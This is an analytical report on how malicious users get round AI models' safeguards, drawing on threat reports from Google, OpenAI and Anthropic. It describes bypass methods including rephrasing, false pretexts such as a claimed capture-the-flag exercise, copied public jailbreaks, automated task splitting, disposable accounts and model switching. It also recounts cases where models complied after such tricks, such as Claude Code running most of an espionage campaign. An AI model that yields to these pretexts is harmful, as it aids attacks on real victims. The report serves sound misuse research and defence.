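# How often people who misuse AI models rely on simple jailbreaks

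## Simple and sophisticated ways round an AI model's safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) forbid customers to use their models for writing malware, running scams, building weapons and much else, and they build safeguards meant to stop the models from helping. People who want that help anyway might write software that tries thousands of prompts until one works, or they might just ask again or claim to be a teacher.

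A *simple bypass* is a way past a safeguard that needs no special skill or tools, such as asking again. A *sophisticated attack* is a bypass that relies on systematic search, optimisation or specialist knowledge of how models work, such as using software to automate the search. How often people use each affects what a company should build first, because a defence against repeated requests is quite different from a defence against automated search.

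### What a malicious user runs into

People who try to misuse an AI model face three kinds of safeguard: refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers that check the traffic, and the monitoring and banning of accounts. Developers layer these deliberately, a strategy that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call defence-in-depth in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. They compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but few holes line up.

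Models learn to refuse certain requests through training, which pushes them towards the kinds of answers that people rate well. Developers also write their own jailbreaks and train the model to resist them. This training makes refusal a tendency rather than a firm rule. Chatbots normally pick their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier research that traces jailbreaks to two causes: the model's tendency to complete tasks conflicts with its safety training, and that training fails to carry over to areas where the model is otherwise capable. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call this layer of protection brittle.

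A *safety classifier* is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. These smaller AI systems read the conversation as it happens and look for dangerous cybersecurity work. When one flags a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that someone who gets slightly past them mostly reaches harmless tasks.

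Persuading a model to continue past a refusal does not disable its classifiers, and there has been disagreement over whether it counts as a jailbreak. When a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it was not one. Anthropic said the researcher had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, a known weakness of nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the classifiers that guard against the worst uses. Under the broader definition, coaxing a model past a refusal can also be a jailbreak, because a refusal is a safeguard. A company that counts only bypassed classifiers will report fewer jailbreaks from the same traffic.

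Account monitoring is slower but covers more. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual conversations and then analyses the summaries together to find conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated propaganda campaign. Under its *Usage Policy*, the company may warn suspected offenders, slow their service, suspend them or ban them permanently. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. Users filed 36,000 appeals, and the company overturned 1,500 bans. The ban total covers policy breaches in general, so it can't be used to work out a jailbreak rate.

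Other companies have comparable arrangements. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such controls, lists the adjustable filters on Google's cloud platform, which cover four categories of harm. It also lists OpenAI's advice that businesses building on its models screen content and verify their customers, though OpenAI does not enforce this.

### From a plain request to automated search

Suppose a bookshop has told its chatbot never to reveal who the murderer is in a detective novel. A customer who wants to know has several options, listed here in rough order of effort.

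| Method | What the user does | In the bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Asks openly and meets no refusal | Asks for a full plot summary, which happens to name the murderer |
| Resubmission | Sends the same refused request again | Asks who did it, meets a refusal, and asks again in a new chat |
| Rephrasing | Asks for the same thing in different words after a refusal | Asks which character goes to prison in the last chapter |
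| Pretext | Gives a false reason or identity to make the request look legitimate | Claims to be proofreading the final chapter |
| Copied public prompt | Pastes a text that somebody else posted and adds the request | Pastes a paragraph from a readers' forum and adds the book's title |
| Task splitting | Divides the project into requests or sessions that each look harmless | Asks in separate chats whether each suspect has an alibi |
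| Automated or optimised search | Runs software that generates, tests and improves prompts | Leaves a program trying thousands of wordings overnight |

The table includes plain requests, though they bypass nothing, because models answer many harmful requests when asked directly. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on fifty harmful biosecurity questions, selected from those that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet would usually refuse. Asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so 77.7% of the time. Someone using o3-mini for this had little need for a jailbreak, so a count of jailbreaks would miss that person.

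Besides false job titles, pretexts include fiction, hypothetical scenarios and questions supposedly asked for a family member, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* summarises research which found that ordinary persuasion (emotional appeals, claims of authority, logical argument) made jailbreaks substantially more likely to work, and that stronger models could be more susceptible to it than weaker ones.

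Copying a published jailbreak takes even less thought. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical public jailbreak into an exploit (the reusable text that gets past the safeguard) and a payload (the harmful request). JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 into 2024, published exploits with a blank at the end for the payload, and its users voted up the ones that worked. Earlier researchers counted 131 communities that shared jailbreak prompts on Reddit, Discord and similar platforms. State-backed hackers have also used publicly available prompts, according to Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which describes the jailbreak attempts it covers as basic.

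Many of the prompts on JailbreakChat were *universal jailbreaks*, in which one technique unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Finding one may well take skill, but other people can then just paste it, so a study of techniques will find more sophistication than a study of users. For the same reason, Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores how hard a technique is to obtain separately from how much effort it takes to use. The scale also separates skill at prompting from skill at hacking, since a person can have one without the other. Universal jailbreaks seem to have become harder to find for at least one model, as Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026.

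Task splitting takes only patience when done by hand, but the same idea can be automated into a sophisticated attack. In the test set that Pramod and colleagues built, each harmful project is split into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and no single request is enough to achieve the goal. Brown and colleagues automated the splitting. A weak model with no safeguards cut each forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, a strong model answered the pieces, and the weak model assembled the result. Against GPT-5, this raised the share of correct answers from 1.3% to 45.3%, or to 50.6% when the team specially trained the weak model to split questions.

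A second difficulty is judging intent. Brown and colleagues give the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 as a real example of task splitting. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He may have split up his questions to hide his purpose, or he may equally have been asking what he wanted to know one question at a time, as people normally do. The questions look the same either way, so an investigator who classifies the case as task splitting is guessing at his motive.

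In one form of automated search, an attacking model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target model's response, with no person involved. In another, software mutates existing prompts and keeps the promising ones; *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites a success rate above 90% for this approach against older models, even from poor starting prompts. Some methods need access to a model's internal workings, which limits them to models whose files the attacker can download. Piet and colleagues left optimised attacks out of their dataset because they considered them less common, costly to run and dependent on expertise. It is plausible that these attacks are less common, but the study assumed this and did not count them.

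### New accounts, stolen access and other models

People also get round safeguards without writing a clever prompt. A banned user can open another account. Google reported in May 2026 that malicious users now do this on an industrial scale, using software that registers accounts automatically and replaces them when the free trials run out, and intermediary services that sell anonymous access to premium models. These methods defeat monitoring but do not make a model more willing to answer. Monitoring suffers because a company can only add up suspicious requests if it knows they came from the same person.

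Stolen access has a similar effect and also makes the traffic appear to come from an innocent customer. Anthropic (2026) described a hacktivist who ran a campaign against several victims using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use somebody's paid account. Such a case may or may not also involve a jailbreak.

*Model switching* means taking a refused request to another model with weaker safeguards. The obvious choice is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own machine, where the developer has no classifier running and no account to close. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. They also report that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. Counting jailbreaks of the big commercial services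 would therefore miss most of the misuse for that crime. Switching also leaves little trace in a company's records, where it may appear only as a user who left after a refusal.

### How common, as a share of what?

How common simple methods are depends on whether one counts accounts or attempts. Suppose that 1,000 accounts try to get past a model's safeguards in a week. If 990 of them make ten simple attempts each and the other ten run automated searches of 1,000 attempts each, there are 9,900 simple attempts and 10,000 automated ones. In that case, 99% of accounts use simple methods, but about half of all attempts are automated.

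We can work out more if we assume that one in 50 simple attempts works, one in 200 automated attempts works, and each attempt is independent of the others. We also assume that a single group controls all ten automated accounts and that every other account belongs to a different person.

| What one counts | Simple | Automated | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (one person or group) | 990 | 1 | 0.1% |
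| Accounts | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Attempts | 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Successful attempts | 198 | 50 | 20% |
| Accounts with at least one success | about 181 | about 10 | 5% |

The bottom row gives the chance that at least one of an account's tries succeeds. For a simple account it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. For an automated one it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A company deciding whom to stop would want to know both that automated searchers nearly always get past the safeguards and that 95% of the accounts that get past them used simple means.

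Harm is missing from the table because no count of successes yields it. One answer might matter more than all the rest put together, and many matter hardly at all. What a success is worth depends on its *uplift*: how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already had. Brown and colleagues express this as a subtraction,

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

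where *T* is a set of harmful tasks, the first rate is the share that an attacker completes by attacking a strong, guarded model, and the second is the share that a weak, unguarded model completes by itself. If the weak model can already do everything, uplift is zero however many jailbreaks succeed.

In a case from June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government put export controls on the model after learning of their report. Anthropic then tested a range of less capable models and found that many could identify the same flaws and every one it tried could write the same demonstration. By the company's own tests, then, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new.

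### What each kind of evidence counts

Controlled tests usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer. This rate means little without the number of tries each request got. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, a related attack that uses specially crafted inputs. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 7% per try, so the same result could be reported as either figure. Tests also don't show what people actually do. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark built to study it.

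Logs of ordinary chatbot use show more directly how people behave, but they are organised by conversation rather than by person. Creo and Castro Fernandez (2025) analysed more than two million conversations in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. One persistent person can be behind hundreds of conversations, and many people who try a jailbreak are curious and mean no harm. Outside investigators can reconstruct a single attack in detail, but they count incidents rather than people, and they miss incidents that left no evidence.

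In a *threat report*, a company describes malicious users it has found and what they did. The usual unit is the *threat actor*, a person or group that a company or investigator has linked to malicious activity, or the operation that actor ran. These reports omit users whom nobody caught, and an operation can be almost any size. Google reported one campaign, covered by Android Authority, that sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that systematic data on how common AI harms are remains limited for most risks. Company threat reports are therefore some of the most direct evidence of what malicious users do.

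## What Google and OpenAI report about state-backed and criminal users

In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a study of how hacking and propaganda groups it already tracked were using the Gemini chatbot. Google reported seeing no "original or persistent" attempts to attack Gemini through prompts. Some users reworded a request or sent it again, and in a handful of cases they pasted in a public jailbreak prompt. Google says all of these attempts failed.

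In the cases Google and OpenAI have described since then, the jailbreak methods mostly stayed simple, but at least one clearly worked. Many other users got what they wanted without having to bypass any safeguards.

### Failed attempts in the January 2025 report

Google describes two jailbreak attempts in detail, both by the same government-backed hacking group. The group pasted public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added its own coding tasks at the end. In one attempt, it asked for code to encode the text of a file and write it into an executable program. Gemini wrote Python code that converted data from one common format to another, but refused when the user asked for the same code in VBScript, an older Windows language. In the other, the group used a different public prompt to ask for a tool that floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Gemini refused, and the user abandoned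 the session.

It's unclear how far the first attempt failed. The user got some code, but the pasted prompt may have added nothing, since Gemini would probably have done a routine format conversion without any jailbreak. In the second attempt, the user gave up on Gemini quickly, but may have kept pursuing the flooding tool with a rival's model or a search engine, where Google couldn't see it.

Other users failed without trying a jailbreak. Some asked for help abusing Google's own products, for example by phishing Gmail users or bypassing the checks on new accounts. Google says they received safety messages and general advice about coding and security. A China-backed group asked for help reverse-engineering a commercial security product but received none.

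### How investigators find and choose cases

Threat reports start from users rather than prompts. Google's team tracks hacking groups through technical signals, including traces of the infrastructure they use, and matches those signals to activity on Google's services. Analysts then review the groups' Gemini prompts with help from a language model. Because the team knows from other evidence who the users are, it can call an ordinary-looking question malicious with some confidence.

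Google's January 2025 report covers the Gemini web app and focuses on government-backed hackers and propaganda groups. It discusses criminals only briefly, mostly describing what underground sellers advertise. The finding about basic methods therefore applies to state-backed users, and we can't assume it holds for fraudsters or people acting alone.

Google found more than 20 China-backed hacking groups using Gemini, along with more than ten backed by Iran, nine by North Korea and three by Russia. It doesn't report how many prompts, refusals or bypass attempts there were, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of refused users tried again.

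A handful of failures is also weak evidence that a method never works. Suppose Google saw five independent attempts with public jailbreak prompts, each with probability *p* of working. The chance of all five failing would be (1 − *p*)⁵, which is still 5% when *p* is 0.45. Five failures therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% standard, a method that works almost half the time. Fifty failures in a row would rule out success rates above about 6%.

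Repeated requests are hard to interpret even when an investigator can read them. One North Korean group kept asking Gemini for code to record from a webcam, even after Gemini had supplied several versions. Google suspected that the group was frustrated with the answers. Software that only counted repeated requests would have recorded this as resubmission, even if the group was dissatisfied with the code.

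Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical misuse. If Google and OpenAI choose in a similar way, their reports will make malicious users look more inventive than they are. Detection may have the opposite effect, because well-known jailbreak prompts are easier to recognise than new techniques. I expect both effects are present, but the published cases don't show which is larger.

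### A false reason that worked

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) gives the first detailed account of a jailbreak that worked. A China-linked group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in an already compromised computer system, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer wouldn't be safe. The user then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which players solve hacking puzzles for points, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The group seems to have learned from this, because it used the same excuse to introduce many later requests about phishing, attacks on particular email services, and web shells, which are hidden programs for controlling a hacked server.

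The bypass needed no special skill, and it is hard to block. Google points out that the same questions would be harmless coming from a real competitor, and Gemini had no way to check whether the user was one. Google says it has since strengthened its classifiers and the model against this kind of attack, but it doesn't report how often the improved version refuses, or how many real competitors it now refuses to help.

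Google described more pretexts in the same report and in two later ones, the February and May 2026 editions of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Names such as APT31 and UNC2814 are labels that investigators give to hacking groups.

| User | Pretext | What Google reports about the result |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked group (November 2025) | Player in a security competition | Gemini refused, then gave useful information |
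| Temp.Zagros, backed by Iran (November 2025) | Student with a final project, or author of a paper | The group met refusals; Google doesn't say whether the pretexts got past them |
| APT31, based in China (February 2026) | Security researcher trying out a tool | The group had Gemini analyse attack techniques against US targets; Google mentions safety responses but not which requests they stopped |
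| UNC2814 (May 2026) | Expert auditing the security of devices | The group used the scenario to research flaws in routers and other devices; Google describes no refusal |
| PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program (May 2026) | Harmless role written into the program's prompt | The program was built to operate a victim's phone using Gemini's answers |

Only the first row describes a model refusing a request, then giving a useful answer after the user supplied a pretext. In the others, it's unclear whether the false story made any difference. People with innocent purposes also tell chatbots to act as experts, in the hope of better answers. To find out whether UNC2814's story was a bypass, someone would have to send the same request without it and see whether Gemini refused. Google still classifies this approach as jailbreaking, and calls it a simple form of prompt injection.

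These groups could research software flaws and attack companies, yet they tried to get past Gemini's safeguards by lying about who they were. Skill at hacking evidently doesn't lead people to use sophisticated jailbreaks when a simple lie might work.

### Harmless-looking pieces

OpenAI publishes a series of threat reports, *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI*. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it reported acting against more than 40 networks of accounts. The October 2025 edition describes Russian-speaking users who were developing software to steal passwords and control other people's computers. ChatGPT refused their openly malicious requests but wrote components for them, such as code to monitor a computer's clipboard and code to send data out through a messaging app. OpenAI argued that none of these components was malicious by itself, but thought the users had probably assembled them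 into malware.

The users kept returning to the same code from a small number of accounts, which gave OpenAI a chance to see the project as a whole. A Russian-speaking malware developer described in the June 2025 edition was more careful, registering accounts with temporary email addresses and using each one for a single conversation about a single improvement to the code. OpenAI called the operation ScopeCreep. The malware, hidden in a copy of a tool for video gamers, doesn't seem to have spread widely.

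Both cases fit the definition of task splitting, but only ScopeCreep points clearly to concealment. Programmers normally build software one part at a time, so the users in the October case may have been working as usual. Throwing away an account after every conversation, as in ScopeCreep, is a simple method but much harder to explain innocently.

Google's January 2025 report describes a request for a similar component. A North Korean group asked Gemini for code to detect whether a program was running inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that security researchers use to examine malware safely. Gemini supplied short pieces of code that performed simple checks. Legitimate software sometimes runs such checks, but for this group they were a step towards hiding malware from researchers.

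Malware can also make the harmless-looking request itself. In September 2025, Google found a program called HONESTCUE that sent Gemini a fixed prompt and received source code. The program then ran that code on the victim's computer to download more malware. Google judged that the prompt was not malicious in itself and was unlikely to look malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware. Training a model to resist jailbreaks would do little to prevent this kind of misuse, because the prompt contains nothing the model should refuse.

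### Work that needed no bypass

These users often wanted work that a chatbot would do for anyone. In May 2026, Google wrote that the most common malicious uses, research and troubleshooting, mirror ordinary ones. The January 2025 report lists translation, help with error messages, and cover letters for North Koreans seeking jobs at Western companies under false identities.

Such work can lead directly to an attack. The group UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and Google soon afterwards saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. Google doesn't describe a jailbreak in either case, but both are more closely connected to real victims than the failed attempts from January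 2025.

The same is true of PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. It prompted Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for Windows commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents into a folder, which an office administrator might also want to do. Because the malware used Qwen, Gemini's safeguards were not involved. In November 2025, Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

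OpenAI's June 2025 report describes similar influence operations and scams. The people behind Sneer Review, a China-linked operation, used ChatGPT to write short social media comments and draft internal performance reviews of their work. A scam network that probably operated from Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate messages offering high pay for trivial online tasks. Refusing to translate job offers or write comments would make a chatbot useless to many honest people, so a company can stop these users only by recognising the operation behind the requests.

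### The refused campaign in Japan

OpenAI's February 2026 report includes a rare account of what a user did after ChatGPT refused a request. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports on what the user called cyber special operations, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators searched online and found matching posts that had attracted little attention.

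The model refused the user's open request and OpenAI reports no jailbreak, so the safeguard succeeded by the usual measures, but the refusal didn't prevent the campaign. OpenAI noted that this operator used more than one AI model, so the user could plausibly have switched to another model to write the plan, though people could also have written it themselves.

The case also suggests that the user who abandoned the session in Google's January 2025 report may still have pursued their goal. OpenAI learned of the campaign only because its user brought progress reports on it to ChatGPT. Without them, OpenAI would have seen a single refusal and no further attempt, much as Google did.

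### Automated hacking without automated jailbreaks

During 2026, Google's reports turned to users who automate much more of their work. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether code for exploiting them worked. This is sophisticated in one sense, but Google describes automated research into flaws in other people's software, not a search for prompts that would get past the model's refusals. Classifying users by the number of prompts they send would confuse the two.

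The May 2026 report also covers the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. This one let an attacker with a valid password get past the second login check on a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the flaw first.

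Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini and doesn't identify the model they did use, so there is no record of what they asked, whether a model refused, or how they responded to any refusal. They may have used an elaborate jailbreak, a pretext, or a model without safeguards. The exploit is good evidence that AI can help criminals find serious flaws, but it doesn't show whether these criminals relied on a simple jailbreak.

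The same report names two of the groups that automate their supply of accounts. UNC6201 tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, and UNC5673 used public tools to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. These tools serve the same purpose as ScopeCreep's disposable accounts but take less manual effort.

By September, attackers were giving whole operations to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case from Google's report that month. The attackers gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions, and in under six hours it planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login details. Buying a stolen account is also a simple way to avoid a provider's fees and bans. Mitchell reports that average underground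 prices for AI-related accounts had more than doubled during the year.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in November that threat actors were increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous systems with several agents. This describes how much of an attack they handed over to AI, whereas Google's January 2025 finding described how users tried to get past refusals, so the two are compatible. A person can start an autonomous attack with a plain request or a false job title. Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill that John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's team, said the attacks exploited unfixed problems with greater speed and scale rather than relying on groundbreaking methods. He was talking about how attackers break into computer systems, so his remark doesn't show how they handle a model's safeguards.

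### Testing the claim that safeguards worked

Both companies say their models refused openly malicious requests, and the cases mostly support this. Gemini refused to write the flooding tool, and ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi. UNC795, a China-based group that used Gemini several days a week, failed to get it to create capabilities that broke Google's rules.

In January 2025, Google concluded that Gemini's safeguards had restricted content that would enhance attackers' capabilities. This broader claim is harder to accept, because the same report describes the code for detecting virtual machines and APT42's use of Gemini to write phishing material, some of it tailored to a US defence organisation. Neither gave the groups an ability that no one had before, but both saved them work. Google's evidence supports calling the safeguards a success only if they were meant to prevent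 new abilities, not all useful help.

Venables and Kiel (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, went further when summarising the findings for Google's customers, writing that built-in safeguards had prevented threat actors from using Gemini for more disruptive purposes. That claim requires evidence that the groups had seriously tried and would otherwise have succeeded, but Google itself found that nobody had made a persistent attempt. The safeguards may well have discouraged people from trying harder, but this evidence can't show how well they would have withstood a persistent attempt.

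The November 2025 competition case is the clearest counterexample. Google says Gemini's guardrails provided safety responses during the activity, which is true of the first request. But the user then got round the refusal by giving a false reason and kept using Gemini, a more important fact that Google reports a few paragraphs earlier but omits from this statement. A safeguard that is triggered and then bypassed shouldn't count as one that worked. The same caution applies to APT31 and Temp.Zagros, where Google mentions safety responses without saying what the users obtained before or after them.

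In several cases, the company's investigation did more to stop the user than the model's refusals did. Temp.Zagros kept using its student pretexts after the model refused requests. It also asked for help with one of its own scripts and pasted it in, revealing an encryption key and the address of the server that controlled its malware. Google used that information to disrupt the wider campaign.

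## What Anthropic's banned accounts and case files show

Anthropic's statistical study of 832 banned accounts doesn't record how anyone got past Claude's safeguards. The company's detailed files on individual users are more useful here. In nine cases from its September 2026 report, Claude or a classifier turned down the user's requests. Anthropic describes what the users did next in seven of those cases. They reworded the request, disguised or split up the work, or used another model.

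### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards flagged some of the accounts, and Anthropic's investigators found others. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to identify the user's hacking techniques, and it doesn't give the number excluded. Accounts that Anthropic closed after one or two bad requests were probably left out.

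For each account, the team summarised what the user had done and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how hackers operate. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Most users wanted help preparing an attack, and few wanted help moving around inside a network they had already broken into.

| What the user wanted from Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
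| Writing malware and similar preparation | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

The paper also reports "defense evasion" by 84.4% of users. In the catalogue, this term means hiding from a victim's security software, not evading Claude's safeguards.

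The study has no category for refusals, pretexts or jailbreaks, so someone who asked plainly for malware and got it would look the same in the data as someone who spent a week on an elaborate jailbreak. It isn't clear whether refused requests count, because the study refers both to techniques people used Claude for and to techniques they asked it for. We therefore can't use the 67.3% figure to work out how often Claude's safeguards failed, or why.

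The risk scores provide some indirect evidence. Each user got a score out of 100, based on the threat they posed, how much Claude contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or possible damage. The score included the user's technical skill. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill explained about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

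Skilled hackers didn't get much more out of Claude, which is weak evidence that getting past its safeguards doesn't take a lot of technical skill. If it did, I would expect them to have got much more, but skill at hacking isn't the same as skill at prompting. The study may also have missed unskilled users whom Claude turned away, because they left too little activity to include.

The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The authors think better detection may explain some of the increase, and they attribute the rest to users asking for more help inside networks they had already broken into. The trend is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks.

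Anthropic can also study only the people it catches on its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. Even so, reviewing the same accounts to record each refusal and what followed it would come closer to measuring the use of simple jailbreaks than anything Anthropic has published.

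### False stories told to Claude Code

The study gave its maximum score of 100 to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, making several requests a second at its peak. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

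The group's operators got Claude to co-operate by claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping to test a client's defences. They had also built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and passed these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and no copy had the whole plan.

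In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic calls this jailbreaking. The announcement's account differs slightly, in that the attackers told Claude that Claude itself was the firm's employee. Neither pretext takes any special skill.

The task splitting is harder to classify, because the group automated it. It may also have been an ordinary way of working, as with the Russian-speaking users in OpenAI's October 2025 report. The group may have split up its attacks mainly for speed, with concealment as a side effect. Anthropic mentions carefully crafted prompts but doesn't describe any refusal before the group used the false story, or say how many versions the group tried. We therefore don't know whether Claude would have refused without the story, or whether the group had to search for one that worked.

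The pretext worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company could see thousands of small tasks that Claude could judge only one at a time.

A criminal had used a similar story earlier that year. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a user who stole data from organisations including hospitals and government bodies and threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consults throughout its work, the user claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts. The same file set out detailed methods of attack.

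This user had to write the pretext only once, and it then accompanied every request, so an investigator could count it as one pretext or as thousands. The practice may be fairly common, since 80% of the accounts in the 832-account study used Claude Code, but Guru and colleagues don't report how many of those accounts had such a file.

None of the other nine cases in the August 2025 report describes a trick to get past a refusal. North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs under false identities mostly asked for routine programming help, and 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps. A British ransomware seller told buyers on criminal forums that his products were only for education and research, but Anthropic doesn't say whether he told Claude the same thing.

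A North Korean hacking group created four accounts in October 2024, and Anthropic's automated systems immediately banned two of them. The group then abandoned the other two without ever sending Claude a prompt. This is the only case in these reports in which a block seems to have made someone give up on Claude altogether.

### What users did after a refusal

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes 37 operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, not counting campaigns to copy Claude's abilities by harvesting its answers. The report mentions a refusal or a block in nine of the 37.

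| User | What Claude or a classifier turned down | What the user did next | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead | Rephrasing |
| Company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Several requests, including work on a dossier that Claude identified as political defamation | Negotiated milder wording and kept building | Rephrasing |
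| User linked to a Chinese police academy | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Prompted again and got guidance that named ten private citizens | Resubmission or rephrasing |
| Iranian malware developer | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Broke projects into harmless-looking web development tasks | Task splitting |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Many requests, though not all | Hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions | Concealment and task splitting |
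| Online platform for virologists | Help with a grant application for research on altering a virus | Sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model | Model switching |
| Bird flu researcher | High-risk virus research, which classifiers block on stronger models | Worked with weaker Claude models | Model switching |
| China-based operation recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas | Not stated | Unknown |
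| Two Iranian surveillance units | Open requests for profiling and propaganda | Not stated, though Claude built many of their surveillance tools | Unknown |

We can't calculate a rate from this table, because Anthropic picked notable cases rather than typical ones. We also can't use the cases to judge how well refusals work, because someone who asks for malware, is refused and gives up never becomes an operation worth writing about. The table could look the same whether refusals stopped 99% of malicious users or hardly any.

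The table shows what some determined people try, but none of the nine is described as running software to search for a prompt that would work. Anthropic's only example of systematic testing on that scale comes from a campaign to copy Claude's abilities.

### Rewording the request

The user at the Central African radio station wanted Claude to help identify real people as militants, which could have got them arrested or killed. Claude refused, and the user settled for a story based on anonymous sources. The refusal didn't stop the propaganda, but it may have prevented the worst part of it. In the same operation, the user was scoring staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed this out, the user gave the criterion a neutral name and kept using it.

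In the Malaysian case, a Turkish technology company used Claude to build a system for running about a thousand fake social media accounts. Claude refused some requests outright and others in part, including one whose language suggested a psychological operation. Anthropic says the user negotiated sanitised wording until the work could continue. The user seems to have learned from each refusal what to leave out.

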